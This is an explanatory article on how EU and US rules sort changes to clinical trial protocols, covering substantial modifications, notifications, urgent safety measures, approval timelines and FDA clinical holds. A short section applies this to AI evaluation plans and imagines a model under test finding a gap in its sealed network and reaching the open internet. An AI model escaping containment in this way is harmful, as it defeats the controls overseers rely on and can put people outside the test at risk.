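# Substantial and non-substantial changes to clinical trial protocols, urgent safety measures, and what they suggest for AI evaluation plans

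## What is being changed, and why does anyone need permission to change it?

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a medicine and record its effects, usually in comparison with another treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). Before the first person joins, the organisers write a protocol, which describes how they will run the trial, and a regulator and an ethics committee have to approve it. Trials often last for years, and many protocols change in that time, for reasons ranging from a newly discovered side effect to a misprint. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing protocols, gives the share that change after ethics approval as between 34% and 59%.

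The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have rules that classify changes to a trial protocol. Some changes need new approval before they take effect, while others only have to be reported or recorded. If participants are in immediate danger, the organisers can act first to protect them and justify the change afterwards. AI developers and outside reviewers face a similar question when they agree how to test a model and then find that the plan has to change, but no law yet classifies those changes.

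### The protocol and the people behind it

A change to a clinical trial protocol can affect almost any part of the trial, because the protocol covers so much. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the main EU law on drug trials, defines a protocol as the document that sets out a trial's objectives, design, methods, statistics and organisation, and the term includes every later version. A protocol that follows the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard for running trials, is much more detailed. It specifies who may and may not join, the dose and how long people take it, which other medicines they may use, the schedule of visits and tests, the rules for stopping, the number of participants and why that number was chosen, and the statistical threshold for success. It also includes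 the sponsor's address and, unless a separate agreement covers them, the insurance and the publication policy.

An endpoint is an outcome the trial measures, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks, and the primary endpoint is the one the main conclusion is based on. Blinding means keeping participants, and often their doctors, from knowing who is getting which treatment. An interim analysis is any comparison of the treatment groups before the trial formally ends. The benefit-risk balance is a judgement about whether the expected gains to participants or public health justify the foreseeable risks and burdens.

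The sponsor is the company, university or other body that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. A company sponsor usually hopes to sell the drug, so it has a financial interest in the result. Investigators, mostly doctors, run the trial at each hospital or clinic and must follow the protocol. The regulator is the public authority that decides whether the trial may go ahead. In the US that is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while in the EU each country where the trial takes place makes its own decision after a shared scientific assessment.

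The ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) reviews the trial on the participants' behalf. The European Medicines Agency's guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no tie to the institution running the trial. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The committee's job continues after the trial starts. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the statement of research ethics that doctors' organisations maintain, says the committee must have the right to monitor ongoing research, recommend changes, suspend the work and withdraw its approval.

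Participants do not vote on the protocol, but they do decide whether to consent to the trial. EU law entitles them to learn about every aspect of the trial that bears on that decision, to refuse, and to leave at any time without giving a reason. Their consent is to a particular trial. If the sponsor later doubles the number of biopsies, participants will have agreed to fewer than they now face, and the investigators may need to ask for their consent again.

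### Two reasons to fix the plan in advance

Article 3 of the EU Regulation allows a trial only if it protects the rights, safety, dignity and well-being of participants, which must prevail over all other interests, and is designed to produce reliable and robust data. The EU's legal test for a "substantial modification", the kind of change that needs approval, is based on the same two concerns.

Protection depends on a fixed plan because reviewers approve a trial by judging its specific risks. They concluded that the benefit-risk balance was acceptable for one dose, one set of safety tests and one group of patients. If the sponsor then raises the dose, drops a blood test or admits people with weak kidneys, that conclusion may still hold, but nobody independent has checked it.

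Changing an endpoint need not hurt anyone in the trial, but it can make the result less credible. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) ties confidence in a trial's conclusions partly to how far the researchers planned the main analysis beforehand and then kept to the protocol. By convention, researchers accept at most a 5% chance of declaring that a useless drug works, but that figure assumes they chose the test before seeing the data. If they instead measure ten unrelated endpoints, test each at the 5% level, and pick the primary endpoint after seeing the results, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only that endpoint can't tell the result from a real effect.

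Even changing the definition of a single endpoint can change a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups, ranged from 0.23 (a large difference) to 0.94 (almost none). Nobody had to falsify a measurement to get either result. The paper also cites a study of 389 trials, a third of which had changed the primary outcome they had entered in a public registry. Those trials reported larger effects than the others. This does not prove that researchers made the changes because of the results, and some changes have good scientific reasons, but it is the pattern one would expect if some researchers did.

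The two purposes also depend on each other. People in a trial accept risk and inconvenience so that others can learn something. If the sponsor changes the trial to get the result it wants, participants took that risk for very little, and future patients may take a drug that does not work.

### One trial, three changes

Imagine that a company is testing a new blood-pressure pill against placebo, on 600 people in 20 hospitals. The primary endpoint is blood pressure after 12 weeks. Some months in, three things happen:

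- Two participants collapse, and their doctors trace the cause to a dangerous interaction between the pill and a common antibiotic. The company wants everyone in the trial to stop combining them.
- An administrator notices that the protocol has an old postal address for one of the hospitals.
- An executive sees an unplanned interim analysis. The pill beats placebo at 6 weeks but not at 12, and the executive proposes to make week 6 the primary endpoint.

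If every change needed approval first, participants would go on taking the antibiotic with the pill while reviewers read the file, and the new postal address would wait in the same queue. For a trial in several EU countries, the law allows reviewers 38 days to assess a change to the trial's core scientific parts once the application is complete, and up to 31 more if they have questions.

Suppose instead that no change needs approval. The company warns every hospital about the antibiotic that afternoon and corrects the address. It also moves the endpoint to week 6 and announces that its drug works. The executive may not even feel dishonest, because six weeks is a defensible time to measure blood pressure, but the change is still a problem because the company chose week 6 after seeing the results.

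All three changes happen in real trials. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments* summarises research by Getz and colleagues, who found that new safety information was the most common reason for amending a trial. Trivial corrections also lead to amendments. The organisers of one US cancer trial, which compared treatments for bowel obstruction in 221 people, made 133 amendments in about five years. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* classes 91 of them as clarifications, including 48 that were plain editing. Only 11 changed the study design. Shifting the time of measurement is common too. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* compared registry entries with published papers for 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. It found a major mismatch in the primary endpoint in 76 trials, and in 32 of those the mismatch was in the timing.

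Reviewing everything would also be expensive. According to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, the UK's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, so amendments outnumbered new studies by well over two to one, even without counting minor changes. According to US estimates from 2016, implementing one amendment cost between $141,000 and $535,000 on average. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that, in reviews of drug-industry trials, sponsors could have avoided a third to a half of the amendments by paying more attention to problems in the protocol, so better planning would still leave at least half.

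The way out has been to treat different changes differently:

- **Approve first.** The sponsor waits for permission when a change could matter to participants' safety or rights, or to the result. The new endpoint belongs here. Approval would not turn week 6 into an honest choice, but people with no stake in the drug would get to ask why the company wants it, and to refuse.
- **Notify or record.** The sponsor makes the change and tells the supervisors, or simply keeps a note of it. The postal address needs no more than that.
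- **Act first and justify later.** The sponsor or investigator removes an immediate danger at once and then explains the step to the reviewers. This is an urgent safety measure, and the warning about the antibiotic is a clear case.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline allows for all three. Under it, ethics committees should require prior approval for every change, except those needed to eliminate immediate hazards and, where local rules permit, those that are purely logistical or administrative. The World Medical Association's declaration is stricter as written. It forbids any amendment without the committee's consideration and approval, and the passage contains no exception for emergencies.

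*The GUIDE-HF protocol*, the plan for a heart-failure trial at a hospital in Xinjiang, China, treats a new telephone number as a minor correction. An amendment must wait for the ethics committee's approval, even when its purpose is safety. But investigators may depart from the protocol immediately to protect a patient, provided that they report it to the committee within 72 hours.

### The same problem in testing AI

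An evaluation plan plays roughly the same role in testing an AI model as a protocol does in a clinical trial. Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new model, whether it can break into computer networks without human help. The plan specifies the exact version of the model and whether the testers will switch off its safeguards. It lists the tasks, perhaps 100 practice networks of varying difficulty. It sets the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (extra training) that testers use to draw out the most the model can do. A model given a clumsy prompt and ten minutes may fail at a task that it would manage with a good prompt and a day. The plan also sets out who or what decides whether the model has solved a task, and a pass rule for judging the overall result. For example, the rule might require the developer to add safeguards before release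 if the model solves at least 20% of the tasks. The last part of the plan is containment, which covers the sealed-off network in which the test runs, the people who watch it, and the conditions under which they shut it down. The developer might agree all this with an independent testing group, a government institute or a large customer. The developer is in a similar position to a drug company sponsoring its own trial, since it supplies the product, often pays for much of the work and gains from a favourable result.

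Both reasons for fixing the plan in advance apply here, though the people who need protection are mostly outside the test. They could be harmed if the model escapes its containment, or later, if the developer releases it after a test that wrongly suggested it was safe. The same three kinds of change also arise. First, halfway through the test, the model finds a gap in the sealed network and reaches the open internet. The testers should cut the connection without waiting for approval. Second, somebody spots a typing error in the plan's contact list. Third, the results show that the model solved 24 of the 100 tasks, and the developer argues that six of those 24 were badly built and far too easy. It asks to leave them out, which would lower the score to 18 out of 94, or 19%, and the model would pass. The developer may be right, because test tasks are sometimes faulty. But nobody has looked for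 faults in the 76 tasks that the model failed, some of which may have been impossible to solve.

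## How does EU law sort changes to an authorised trial?

In the EU, a sponsor needs approval for a change only if it is a "substantial modification". Article 2(2)(13) of the Clinical Trials Regulation defines that term in one sentence. Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025), whose Annex IV lists many examples. The Questions and Answers are not legally binding, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the Regulation means. But national regulators refer sponsors to Annex IV to classify changes, as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Clinical trials* (2026) still did in June 2026.

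The Commission revises the document often. Version 7 dates from January 2025 and version 7.2 from 27 March 2026. The European Medical Writers Association (EMWA, 2026) lists additions in version 7.2 on interim results, serious breaches of the rules and inspection reports from outside the EU, but none on modifications.

### What makes a change substantial

The definition covers "any change to any aspect of the clinical trial", which includes changes outside the protocol. A sponsor may need approval to buy a new insurance policy, alter its recruitment procedure or move the drug's manufacture to another country. Article 15 always requires approval to add a hospital or clinic, or to replace a principal investigator, the person who leads the trial team at one of these sites.

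A change counts as a modification only if the sponsor makes it after the authorities have announced a decision on the trial. Until then, the sponsor is still revising its application. The Commission concludes from this that a sponsor usually can't apply for two modifications at once.

The change must also be "likely" to have a substantial impact, so the sponsor has to predict its effects. A sponsor can't halve the number of blood tests, wait a year, and then call the change non-substantial because nobody was harmed. Almost any change could affect safety through some improbable chain of events, and the word "likely" excludes those cases. The Regulation sets no percentage threshold for "likely".

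It is harder to say when an impact is "substantial". The European Commission explains the word as "significant", which adds little, and tells sponsors to judge case by case. The Regulation refers to impact, not harm, so a change that makes a trial safer can still need approval. Annex IV lists both adding and removing an independent safety board, and both increasing and decreasing the number of participants. This is reasonable because an improvement in one respect may cause a problem in another that the sponsor has overlooked. For example, monthly X-rays might catch a side effect early, but they also expose participants to more radiation.

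Finally, the impact can be on either participants' safety or rights or the reliability and robustness of the data. Storing participants' personal data outside the EU is unlikely to make anyone ill or alter the results, but it affects their rights, and Annex IV classes it as substantial. A new way of measuring the primary endpoint may leave participants no worse off but still affect the data. If the blood-pressure company in the earlier example replaced hospital readings with home readings, the main risk would be to the data, because home readings tend to be lower.

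### From a new trial to a corrected misprint

The European Commission expects the sponsor to apply for a new authorisation if a modification, or several together, would turn the trial into a completely different one. Its examples include the unplanned introduction of another experimental drug, a change of main objective, and a new placebo group that the sponsor neither planned nor justified.

With a substantial modification, the trial keeps its authorisation, but the sponsor must wait for approval before making the change. Article 25 requires the application to describe the change and the reasons for it, with supporting data where necessary, and to set out the consequences for participants and for the trial's data. *Subsequent Modifications*, a page of advice from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German regulator for vaccines and biological medicines, warns sponsors that neither "clarification"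 nor the statement that an authority asked for the change is a sufficient explanation on its own.

A notified change needs no approval, but supervisors have to know about it. Article 81(9) requires the sponsor to keep information about these changes up to date in the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), the online portal for EU trials. For example, if the sponsor hires a contractor to take over some of its tasks, an inspector needs to know who is now doing the work. Regulators often call these changes "81.9 non-substantial modifications", which makes them easy to confuse with ordinary non-substantial modifications.

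The sponsor records an ordinary non-substantial modification, such as a corrected misprint, in the trial master file, an archive that inspectors can ask to see. CTIS has no function for submitting such a change separately, and the sponsor includes it in the next application for a substantial modification to the same part of the dossier. If the authorities refuse that application, the documents go back to their old wording, and the sponsor has to include the corrections again in the next one.

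Annex IV is most helpful where it gives different treatment to changes that look alike:

| What changes | Approval first | Notify | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | A different primary or secondary endpoint | | Adding or dropping an exploratory endpoint, if this hardly affects how the trial runs |
| Analyses | Adding or dropping an interim analysis that the protocol does not provide for | | |
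| Length of the trial | Longer treatment, different visits or a new definition of the trial's end | A significantly longer trial with none of those changes | An increase of under 10% |
| Number of participants | A different total | | A different split between countries, with the same total |
| Investigator's brochure (the summary of what is known about the drug) | New data that affect the benefit-risk balance | An annual update without such data | |
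| Sponsor | A new sponsor, with new insurance or a new legal representative | A new name for the same company | A new post-office box |
| Hospitals and clinics | Opening a site | | Closing a site |
| Documents for participants | A significant change in content | | Language corrections |

An exploratory endpoint is an outcome that researchers examine for ideas but don't base the trial's conclusions on. Adding one changes little unless it requires extra visits or tests, whereas adding a primary or secondary endpoint changes the question that the trial answers.

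Annex IV is stricter about interim analyses than about delays. A trial planned for 24 months can run two months longer (about 8%) with only a note in the file. A much longer extension requires only a notification, provided that nobody takes the drug for longer, the visits stay the same and the protocol's definition of the end of the trial doesn't change. The typical case is presumably a trial that recruits slowly. An unplanned interim analysis may take an afternoon and involve no participants, but it gives the sponsor information about the result while the sponsor can still change the trial.

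Some entries are less intuitive. Replacing hospital visits with remote ones needs approval because Annex IV counts this as a reduction in visits, although many participants would welcome it. Closing a site needs only a record, which seems lenient if its participants then face a long journey. Even the change of postal address in the earlier example needs approval if the hospital has moved to a building that may be less suitable for the trial.

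The entries on participant numbers overlap. The column for substantial modifications includes "any change" in the total that the protocol does not provide for, but the column for changes that need only a record allows an "insignificant" increase or decrease. A sponsor that wants to recruit 606 people instead of 600 could cite either column.

Changing who may join a trial needs approval if the change is likely to significantly affect participants or the trial's scientific value. The Danish Medicines Agency gives an example of a change that doesn't. Many protocols exclude anyone who is already in another trial. Some trials of authorised products, such as flu vaccines, now include so many people that this exclusion can leave other trials short of recruits. The agency regards it as non-substantial to replace the blanket exclusion with a case-by-case judgement for this reason.

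### Is a new primary endpoint a modification or a new trial?

The executive who wants to move the blood-pressure trial's primary endpoint from week 12 to week 6 clearly needs permission, but it is less clear whether the company should apply for a substantial modification or a new trial. In Annex IV, the European Commission lists a change of primary endpoint first among the substantial modifications to a protocol. But in paragraph 130 of the same document, it includes the same change among those that result in a new trial.

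If the company applies for a substantial modification and the authorities refuse, it can continue the trial with the old endpoint. If it needs a new authorisation, it has to submit a complete dossier and go through the longer procedure for first applications. It would presumably also have to explain what will happen to the people already taking part.

One could reconcile the two passages by the size of the change, since paragraph 130 is about changes so extensive that the trial becomes completely new. Switching the primary endpoint from blood pressure to the number of deaths would then create a new trial, while switching it from one week to another would be a substantial modification. This reading is sensible, but the paragraph does not limit its example to large changes. It refers to the primary endpoint "of the clinical trial in all phases", and it is unclear whether this means every stage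 of one trial or trials at every stage of a drug's development.

The wording of the Regulation fits Annex IV better. It defines a substantial modification as any change to any aspect of a trial that is likely to have a substantial impact, and the definition sets no point at which a change is too large to count as a modification. Still, the Commission has a reason to want a limit. Reviewers of a modification look mainly at what is changing, so a sponsor could make a series of modifications and end up running a trial that nobody had ever assessed as a whole.

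Until the Commission or a court clears this up, a sponsor that wants to change its primary endpoint has good reason to ask the authorities how to file the change. The Commission recommends asking whenever there is doubt.

### The sponsor classifies its own changes

The sponsor decides which kind of change it is making, so regulators do not have to examine every corrected misprint. But the sponsor also gains most from a lenient classification, since a notified change can take effect at once, while a substantial modification can take about three months.

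CTIS does not check whether the sponsor has chosen the right route for a change. For example, a sponsor can submit a new version of the investigator's brochure as a substantial modification or as a notified change, and the software cannot determine from the document which is correct. If a sponsor misuses the notification route, the European Commission expects the countries concerned to take corrective measures. Under Article 77 of the Regulation, a country can revoke the trial's authorisation, suspend the trial or require the sponsor to modify it. The Danish Medicines Agency says the sponsor must be able to justify its classification during monitoring visits and inspections.

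These checks usually come after the change has taken effect. The delay hardly matters for a new telephone number, but if a sponsor wrongly classifies a dose increase as non-substantial, participants may have taken the higher dose for months before an inspector reviews the change.

A sponsor can't use the notification route for a change that leads to a substantial one, which makes it harder to avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones. For example, when a trial passes to another company, a notification is enough if the consequences are purely administrative, but the transfer needs approval if the new company needs different insurance.

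Both the Commission and the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut point out that notified changes can add up to a substantial modification. Suppose a sponsor extends its trial by a year, hands some of its tasks to a new contractor, and reassigns responsibilities between itself and a co-sponsor. Annex IV allows notification for each of these changes. Together, they could mean that different people are collecting the data under different supervision from mid-trial onwards, which a regulator might reasonably want to assess. But the Questions and Answers give no threshold number of changes and no period over which to count them, so the sponsor has to keep its own tally and recognise when the changes together have become substantial.

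Since February 2026, sponsors have been able to notify more kinds of change through CTIS. Before then, a sponsor sometimes had to apply for a substantial modification merely because the portal had no other way to edit a field. The Danish Medicines Agency's *New functionalities in the CTIS-module Non-substantial modification* (2026), a notice from 9 February, lists what sponsors can now edit by notification. They can change the trial's length, number of participants, medical condition, source of funding and age range, though they can't add minors. They can remove a co-sponsor but not add one. They can also edit every section of the protocol's entry in the portal and upload new protocol documents.

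The software has changed, but the legal definition is the same as before. A sponsor can now upload a protocol with a new primary endpoint as a notified change, but doing so would break the law. For careful sponsors, the new functions remove a pointless wait. But the old portal was a crude safeguard, because nobody could alter those fields without a review. More now depends on the sponsor's judgement and on the inspectors who check it later.

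### How long approval takes

The Regulation sets a deadline for each step of an approval, and the steps depend on what the sponsor wants to change. Part I of a trial's dossier covers the core science, including the protocol, the drug and the benefit-risk balance. All the countries where the trial takes place assess Part I together, led by one "reporting" country. Part II covers matters that each country assesses for itself, such as consent forms, recruitment, payments to participants and the suitability of the hospitals.

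Suppose that the blood-pressure company has hospitals in five countries and wants to change its protocol, which belongs to Part I. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Validation, 6 days.** The reporting country checks that the application is complete and concerns Part I. The other countries can comment in the first five days. If something is missing, the company gets up to 10 days to supply it, and the reporting country then has 5 days to check again.
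2. **Assessment, 38 days.** The reporting country drafts a report in 19 days, all five countries review it in the next 12, and the reporting country completes it in 7.
3. **Questions, up to 31 more days.** The company has at most 12 days to answer, the countries have 12 to review the answers, and the reporting country has 7 to finish its report.
4. **Decision, 5 days.** Each country tells the company whether it authorises the change, authorises it with conditions or refuses.

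A complete application that raises no questions therefore takes at most 6 + 38 + 5 = 49 days. Questions bring the total to 80. If the company also had to complete its application, the maximum is:

6 + 10 + 5 + 38 + 31 + 5 = 95 days

People usually quote a figure of 96 days, as in *The Proposed European Biotech Act, 100 Days On* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Jones Day. No step in the Regulation accounts for the extra day. A different way of counting doesn't seem to explain it either, because adding the steps in the same way for a first application gives 10 + 10 + 5 + 45 + 31 + 5 = 106 days, which matches Jones Day's figure for that procedure. The discrepancy has little practical importance because CTIS generates the timetable for each application and takes account of weekends and public holidays in the countries concerned, so the actual dates may differ from the simple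 sum anyway.

For gene therapies and other advanced or biotechnology products, the reporting country can add 50 days to consult experts. Changes that concern only Part II are somewhat quicker, because each country has 38 days after validation to assess the change and announce its decision, with up to 31 more if it asks questions.

If the sponsor misses the deadline for answering questions about Part I, its application lapses in all five countries. The Commission also expects there to be time for only one round of questions, so a poor answer may lead to a refusal that a second round could have avoided.

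Countries normally follow the reporting country's favourable conclusion, but each makes its own decision. A country can disagree if the change would give participants worse treatment than they would normally get there or break certain national laws, or if the country raised concerns about safety or the data during the assessment. It must refuse if its ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. When one country refuses and the others approve, the trial has more than one valid protocol. The sponsor can apply for a further modification to restore a single protocol. Until then, hospitals in different countries may follow different rules, even though the system is supposed to protect the reliability of the data.

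An application that covers both parts gets a single decision in each country. If a country objects only to the new consent form, it has to refuse the protocol change as well.

### Why a second application usually has to wait

While one application for a Part I change is under assessment, the sponsor can't submit another. The European Commission derives this rule from the Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, which must come after a decision. While a decision is pending, there is nothing settled to modify. There is also a practical argument for the rule. If the protocol could change while several countries were assessing it, some of them might approve an outdated version.

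The wait lasts until every country has decided or given tacit approval by missing its deadline. An application to add a country to the trial also blocks Part I changes, and that procedure takes up to 52 days, or longer if there are questions. The rules are looser for Part II, where the sponsor can have separate changes under assessment in different countries, but only one at a time in each. The same restrictions apply to notified changes, so these can be delayed too.

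Suppose the blood-pressure company applies to add a secondary endpoint. Ten days later, it learns that people with mild kidney disease clear the pill more slowly than expected. They are in no immediate danger, but the company wants to stop enrolling them. It can wait for the first decision, which may come on day 95, and then apply for the second change, which may take another 95 days. Or it can withdraw the first application and submit a new one covering both changes, which gets the kidney exclusion assessed sooner but loses the work already done on the endpoint. If participants were in immediate danger, the company could take an urgent safety measure and apply for the modification afterwards.

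The queue gives sponsors an incentive to save up changes and submit them together. This reduces the number of applications, but it may delay a useful correction until the sponsor has enough other changes to submit with it. Reviewers also get larger packages to assess within the same 38 days.

The rule is especially awkward when a principal investigator becomes unavailable. Article 15 requires approval for a replacement, but the sponsor may be unable to apply if the country is already assessing another modification. The Commission recommends waiting, provided that the approved investigator remains responsible and has delegated the main duties to qualified colleagues. If the investigator has died or is seriously ill, the sponsor can appoint a replacement without prior approval and submit an urgent application as soon as possible. Article 15 contains no such exception. The Commission added it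 through guidance, presumably because the site would otherwise have participants but nobody in charge of the trial.

### The proposal to shorten the clock

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, which would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation and several other laws. It aims partly to make Europe more attractive for research. According to Jones Day, approval of a multinational trial takes an average of 113 days in the EU, compared with 60 in other regions, and the EU's share of commercial trials has fallen from 22% to 12% over the past decade.

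For substantial modifications, the proposal would cut the maximum from 96 days to 47, or to 33 if the authorities ask no questions. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)* (2026), which sets the present and proposed articles side by side, makes it possible to see where the time would come from:

| Step for a Part I change | Present law | Proposal |
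|---|---|---|
| Validation | 6 days | 4 days, within the assessment period |
| Completing a faulty application | Up to 15 more days | Within the assessment period, by day 14 |
| Assessment | 38 days from validation | 28 days from submission |
| Questions | Up to 31 more days | Up to 14 more days |
| Decision | 5 days | 5 days |
| Complete application, no questions | 49 days | 33 days |
| Maximum | 95 days by addition, 96 as usually quoted | 47 days |

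Part of the saving comes from starting the assessment period on the day of submission. At present, an incomplete application delays the sponsor but doesn't reduce the reporting country's time for assessment, because the country gets 19 days after validation to write the draft report. Under the proposal, the draft would be due on day 21 however long validation took. A sponsor would have at most four days to complete an incomplete application, and the reporting country would have until day 14 to confirm that nothing was missing, which could leave it a week to write the draft.

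The other countries would lose even more time. Their joint review would shrink from 12 days to 3, and they would have fewer grounds for objecting. They could still refuse a modification that gave participants inferior treatment or broke national law, and raise matters that would lead an ethics committee to give a negative opinion. But the proposal drops the separate ground for disagreeing over participants' safety and the reliability of the data, the two concerns on which the definition of a substantial modification is based. Supporters can reply that the reporting country would already have examined both, and that having five countries repeat the same work adds delay without much protection. That argument depends on the quality of the reporting country's review, which would also have less time under the proposal.

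The proposal would also end the strict queue. A sponsor could submit a "parallel substantial modification" while another was under assessment, as long as the two concerned "distinct and independent aspects" of the dossier and the authorities could assess them at the same time. The reporting country would check this during validation. A sponsor could probably submit a new factory for the drug and a new questionnaire for participants in parallel, but probably not a new primary endpoint and a new number of participants, because statisticians use the endpoint to calculate how many people a trial needs. The proposal also rewrites the definition of a substantial modification, so that a change would count as one once at least one country had decided on the original application. This would remove the wording from which the Commission derived the queue.

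None of this is law yet. About a hundred days after the proposal appeared, Jones Day expected that negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission might begin in the last quarter of 2026, with adoption no earlier than the end of the year. On that timetable, the present deadlines still apply in December 2026. FAST-EU, a voluntary pilot in 23 member states, has been testing a 70-day limit for multinational trials since January 2026. It covers only first applications, so it provides no direct evidence on whether regulators could assess a modification in 47 days.

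## How do the US rules for investigational drugs sort changes?

In the United States, a drug company can sometimes change a trial on the day it notifies the FDA. Before testing an unapproved drug on people, the company, called the sponsor, has to file an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the trial protocols and what the sponsor knows about the drug's chemistry and its effects on animals. The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Later protocol changes have no waiting period. The sponsor can make them once the FDA has received them and the institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics committee, has approved them. If FDA reviewers then find a serious problem, they can order the sponsor to stop.

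The main rule is section 312.30 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, part of the government's online edition of the Code, dates the section's last amendment to August 2009, and the same text was in force in June 2026. The sections on information amendments and annual reports have not changed since 2002. The FDA proposed most of the system in 1983 and adopted it in 1987, and it published its reasons both times.

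### New protocols, changed protocols and new investigators

One IND can cover several trials of the same drug. If the blood-pressure company wants to add a trial in people with diabetes, it sends the FDA a "new protocol" amendment, with a brief description of the most clinically significant differences from its earlier protocols. The new trial can begin without another 30-day wait once the FDA has received the protocol and the IRB has approved it, in either order.

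Whether a sponsor has to submit an amendment when it changes an existing protocol depends on the phase of the trial. Phase 1 trials are the first in humans and generally involve 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials may include several thousand. In Phase 1, the sponsor has to submit an amendment only if the change significantly affects participants' safety. In Phases 2 and 3, it also has to submit one if the change significantly affects the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study.

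The regulation gives these examples of changes that require an amendment:

- any increase in the dose, or in how long each participant takes the drug, beyond what the protocol allows
- a significant increase in the number of participants
- a significant change in design, such as adding or dropping a control group
- a new test or procedure to detect a side effect or make it less likely
- the removal of a test that monitors safety

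The word "significant" applies to increases in the number of participants but not to increases in the dose. Recruiting 606 people instead of 600 probably needs no amendment, whereas raising the dose from 10 to 11 milligrams does, if 10 was the limit. But a Phase 1 protocol can set out a method for choosing doses instead of a fixed dose, and an increase that follows the method is not a change to the protocol.

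The amendment can be short. The sponsor describes the change, identifies the protocol it applies to and, where necessary, cites the technical evidence for it. For example, a sponsor that wants to keep people on a drug for six months instead of one should cite the animal studies that support the longer exposure.

The third kind of amendment adds an investigator. The new investigator can start work at once, and the sponsor has 30 days to tell the FDA. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983) explained that the agency checks whether each new investigator is qualified and eligible to receive experimental drugs. An unqualified investigator could therefore already be treating participants when the FDA makes that check.

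### Changes that reach the FDA later, or not at all

Section 312.31 requires sponsors to submit an "information amendment" for essential information that involves no protocol change and belongs in no other report, such as new toxicology results, new chemistry data or the end of a trial. Sponsors should submit these amendments as necessary but, if feasible, no more than once every 30 days.

Manufacturing changes often belong here. One commenter on the 1983 proposal argued that producing a drug in larger batches should not need an amendment if the formula stayed the same. FDA disagreed in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which accompanied the final rule of 1987. Larger batches may require different equipment, which can change how hard a tablet is and how quickly it dissolves, and therefore how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream.

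Other changes can wait for the annual report, which the sponsor submits within 60 days of the anniversary of the IND taking effect. Under section 312.33, the report covers the progress of each trial, the most frequent and most serious side effects, deaths, dropouts, significant manufacturing changes and plans for the coming year. It also describes significant changes to Phase 1 protocols that the sponsor has not already reported. If a sponsor redesigns part of a Phase 1 trial just after an anniversary in a way that does not significantly affect safety, the FDA may not learn of it for about 14 months.

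A minor change to the design of a later trial may take even longer to reach the agency. The FDA explained in 1987 that the sponsor may not have to report the change until applying to sell the drug, which could be years later.

| Change | How the FDA learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| New trial under the same IND | Protocol amendment | Before the trial starts |
| Phase 1 change that significantly affects safety | Protocol amendment | Before the change |
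| Phase 2 or 3 change that significantly affects safety, scope or scientific quality | Protocol amendment | Before the change |
| New investigator | Protocol amendment | Within 30 days after the investigator joins |
| New toxicology or chemistry data | Information amendment | As necessary, if feasible no more than every 30 days |
| Other significant Phase 1 change | Annual report | Within 60 days of the anniversary |
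| Minor Phase 2 or 3 change | Possibly only the marketing application | When the sponsor applies to sell the drug |

The IRB reviews many more changes than the FDA does. Investigators need its approval before they modify a study it has approved, as WCG, a company that runs review boards, explains to its clients. The only exception is a change that removes an apparent immediate hazard. Even a change too small to concern the FDA may therefore have to wait for the board.

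To keep that wait short, section 56.110 lets boards use an "expedited" procedure for minor changes to research they have already approved, during the approval period of up to a year. The chair or one or more experienced members can approve the change without a meeting of the full board. They can't reject it, because only a review under the ordinary procedure can lead to a refusal, according to FindLaw's *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*, which reproduces the section as of January 2025. The board has to keep its other members informed of expedited approvals. To protect participants, the FDA can restrict or end a board's use of the procedure.

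The section does not define a "minor" change. SACHRP (2011), a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, recommended how to define it. Someone at the board has to decide whether a change is minor before the chair can approve it alone. This is a useful check on the sponsor, which decides for itself whether to send the FDA an amendment.

### What can the FDA do once it has read the change?

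The FDA's main power is the clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. During a hold on an ongoing trial, investigators can't start new participants on the drug. They should also take existing participants off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

The grounds for a hold, like the duty to submit an amendment, depend on the phase. In Phase 1, the FDA can impose a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the investigator's brochure is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the IND contains too little information to assess the risks. A further ground concerns trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude men or women who could have children. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also impose a hold if the protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated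 objectives".

The agency can write or telephone to point out a problem without ordering a hold, but under section 312.41 such comments are only advisory. The sponsor doesn't have to change the trial or reply.

This leaves a gap for changes that damage the evidence without endangering anyone. Suppose the executive from the blood-pressure company moves the primary endpoint of a Phase 3 trial from week 12 to week 6 after seeing the results. The company must submit an amendment, because the change affects scientific quality, and get the IRB's approval. But a trial can measure blood pressure at week 6, so if the company rewrites the trial's objective to match, the design may not be "clearly deficient" to meet it, and the FDA might have no grounds for a hold.

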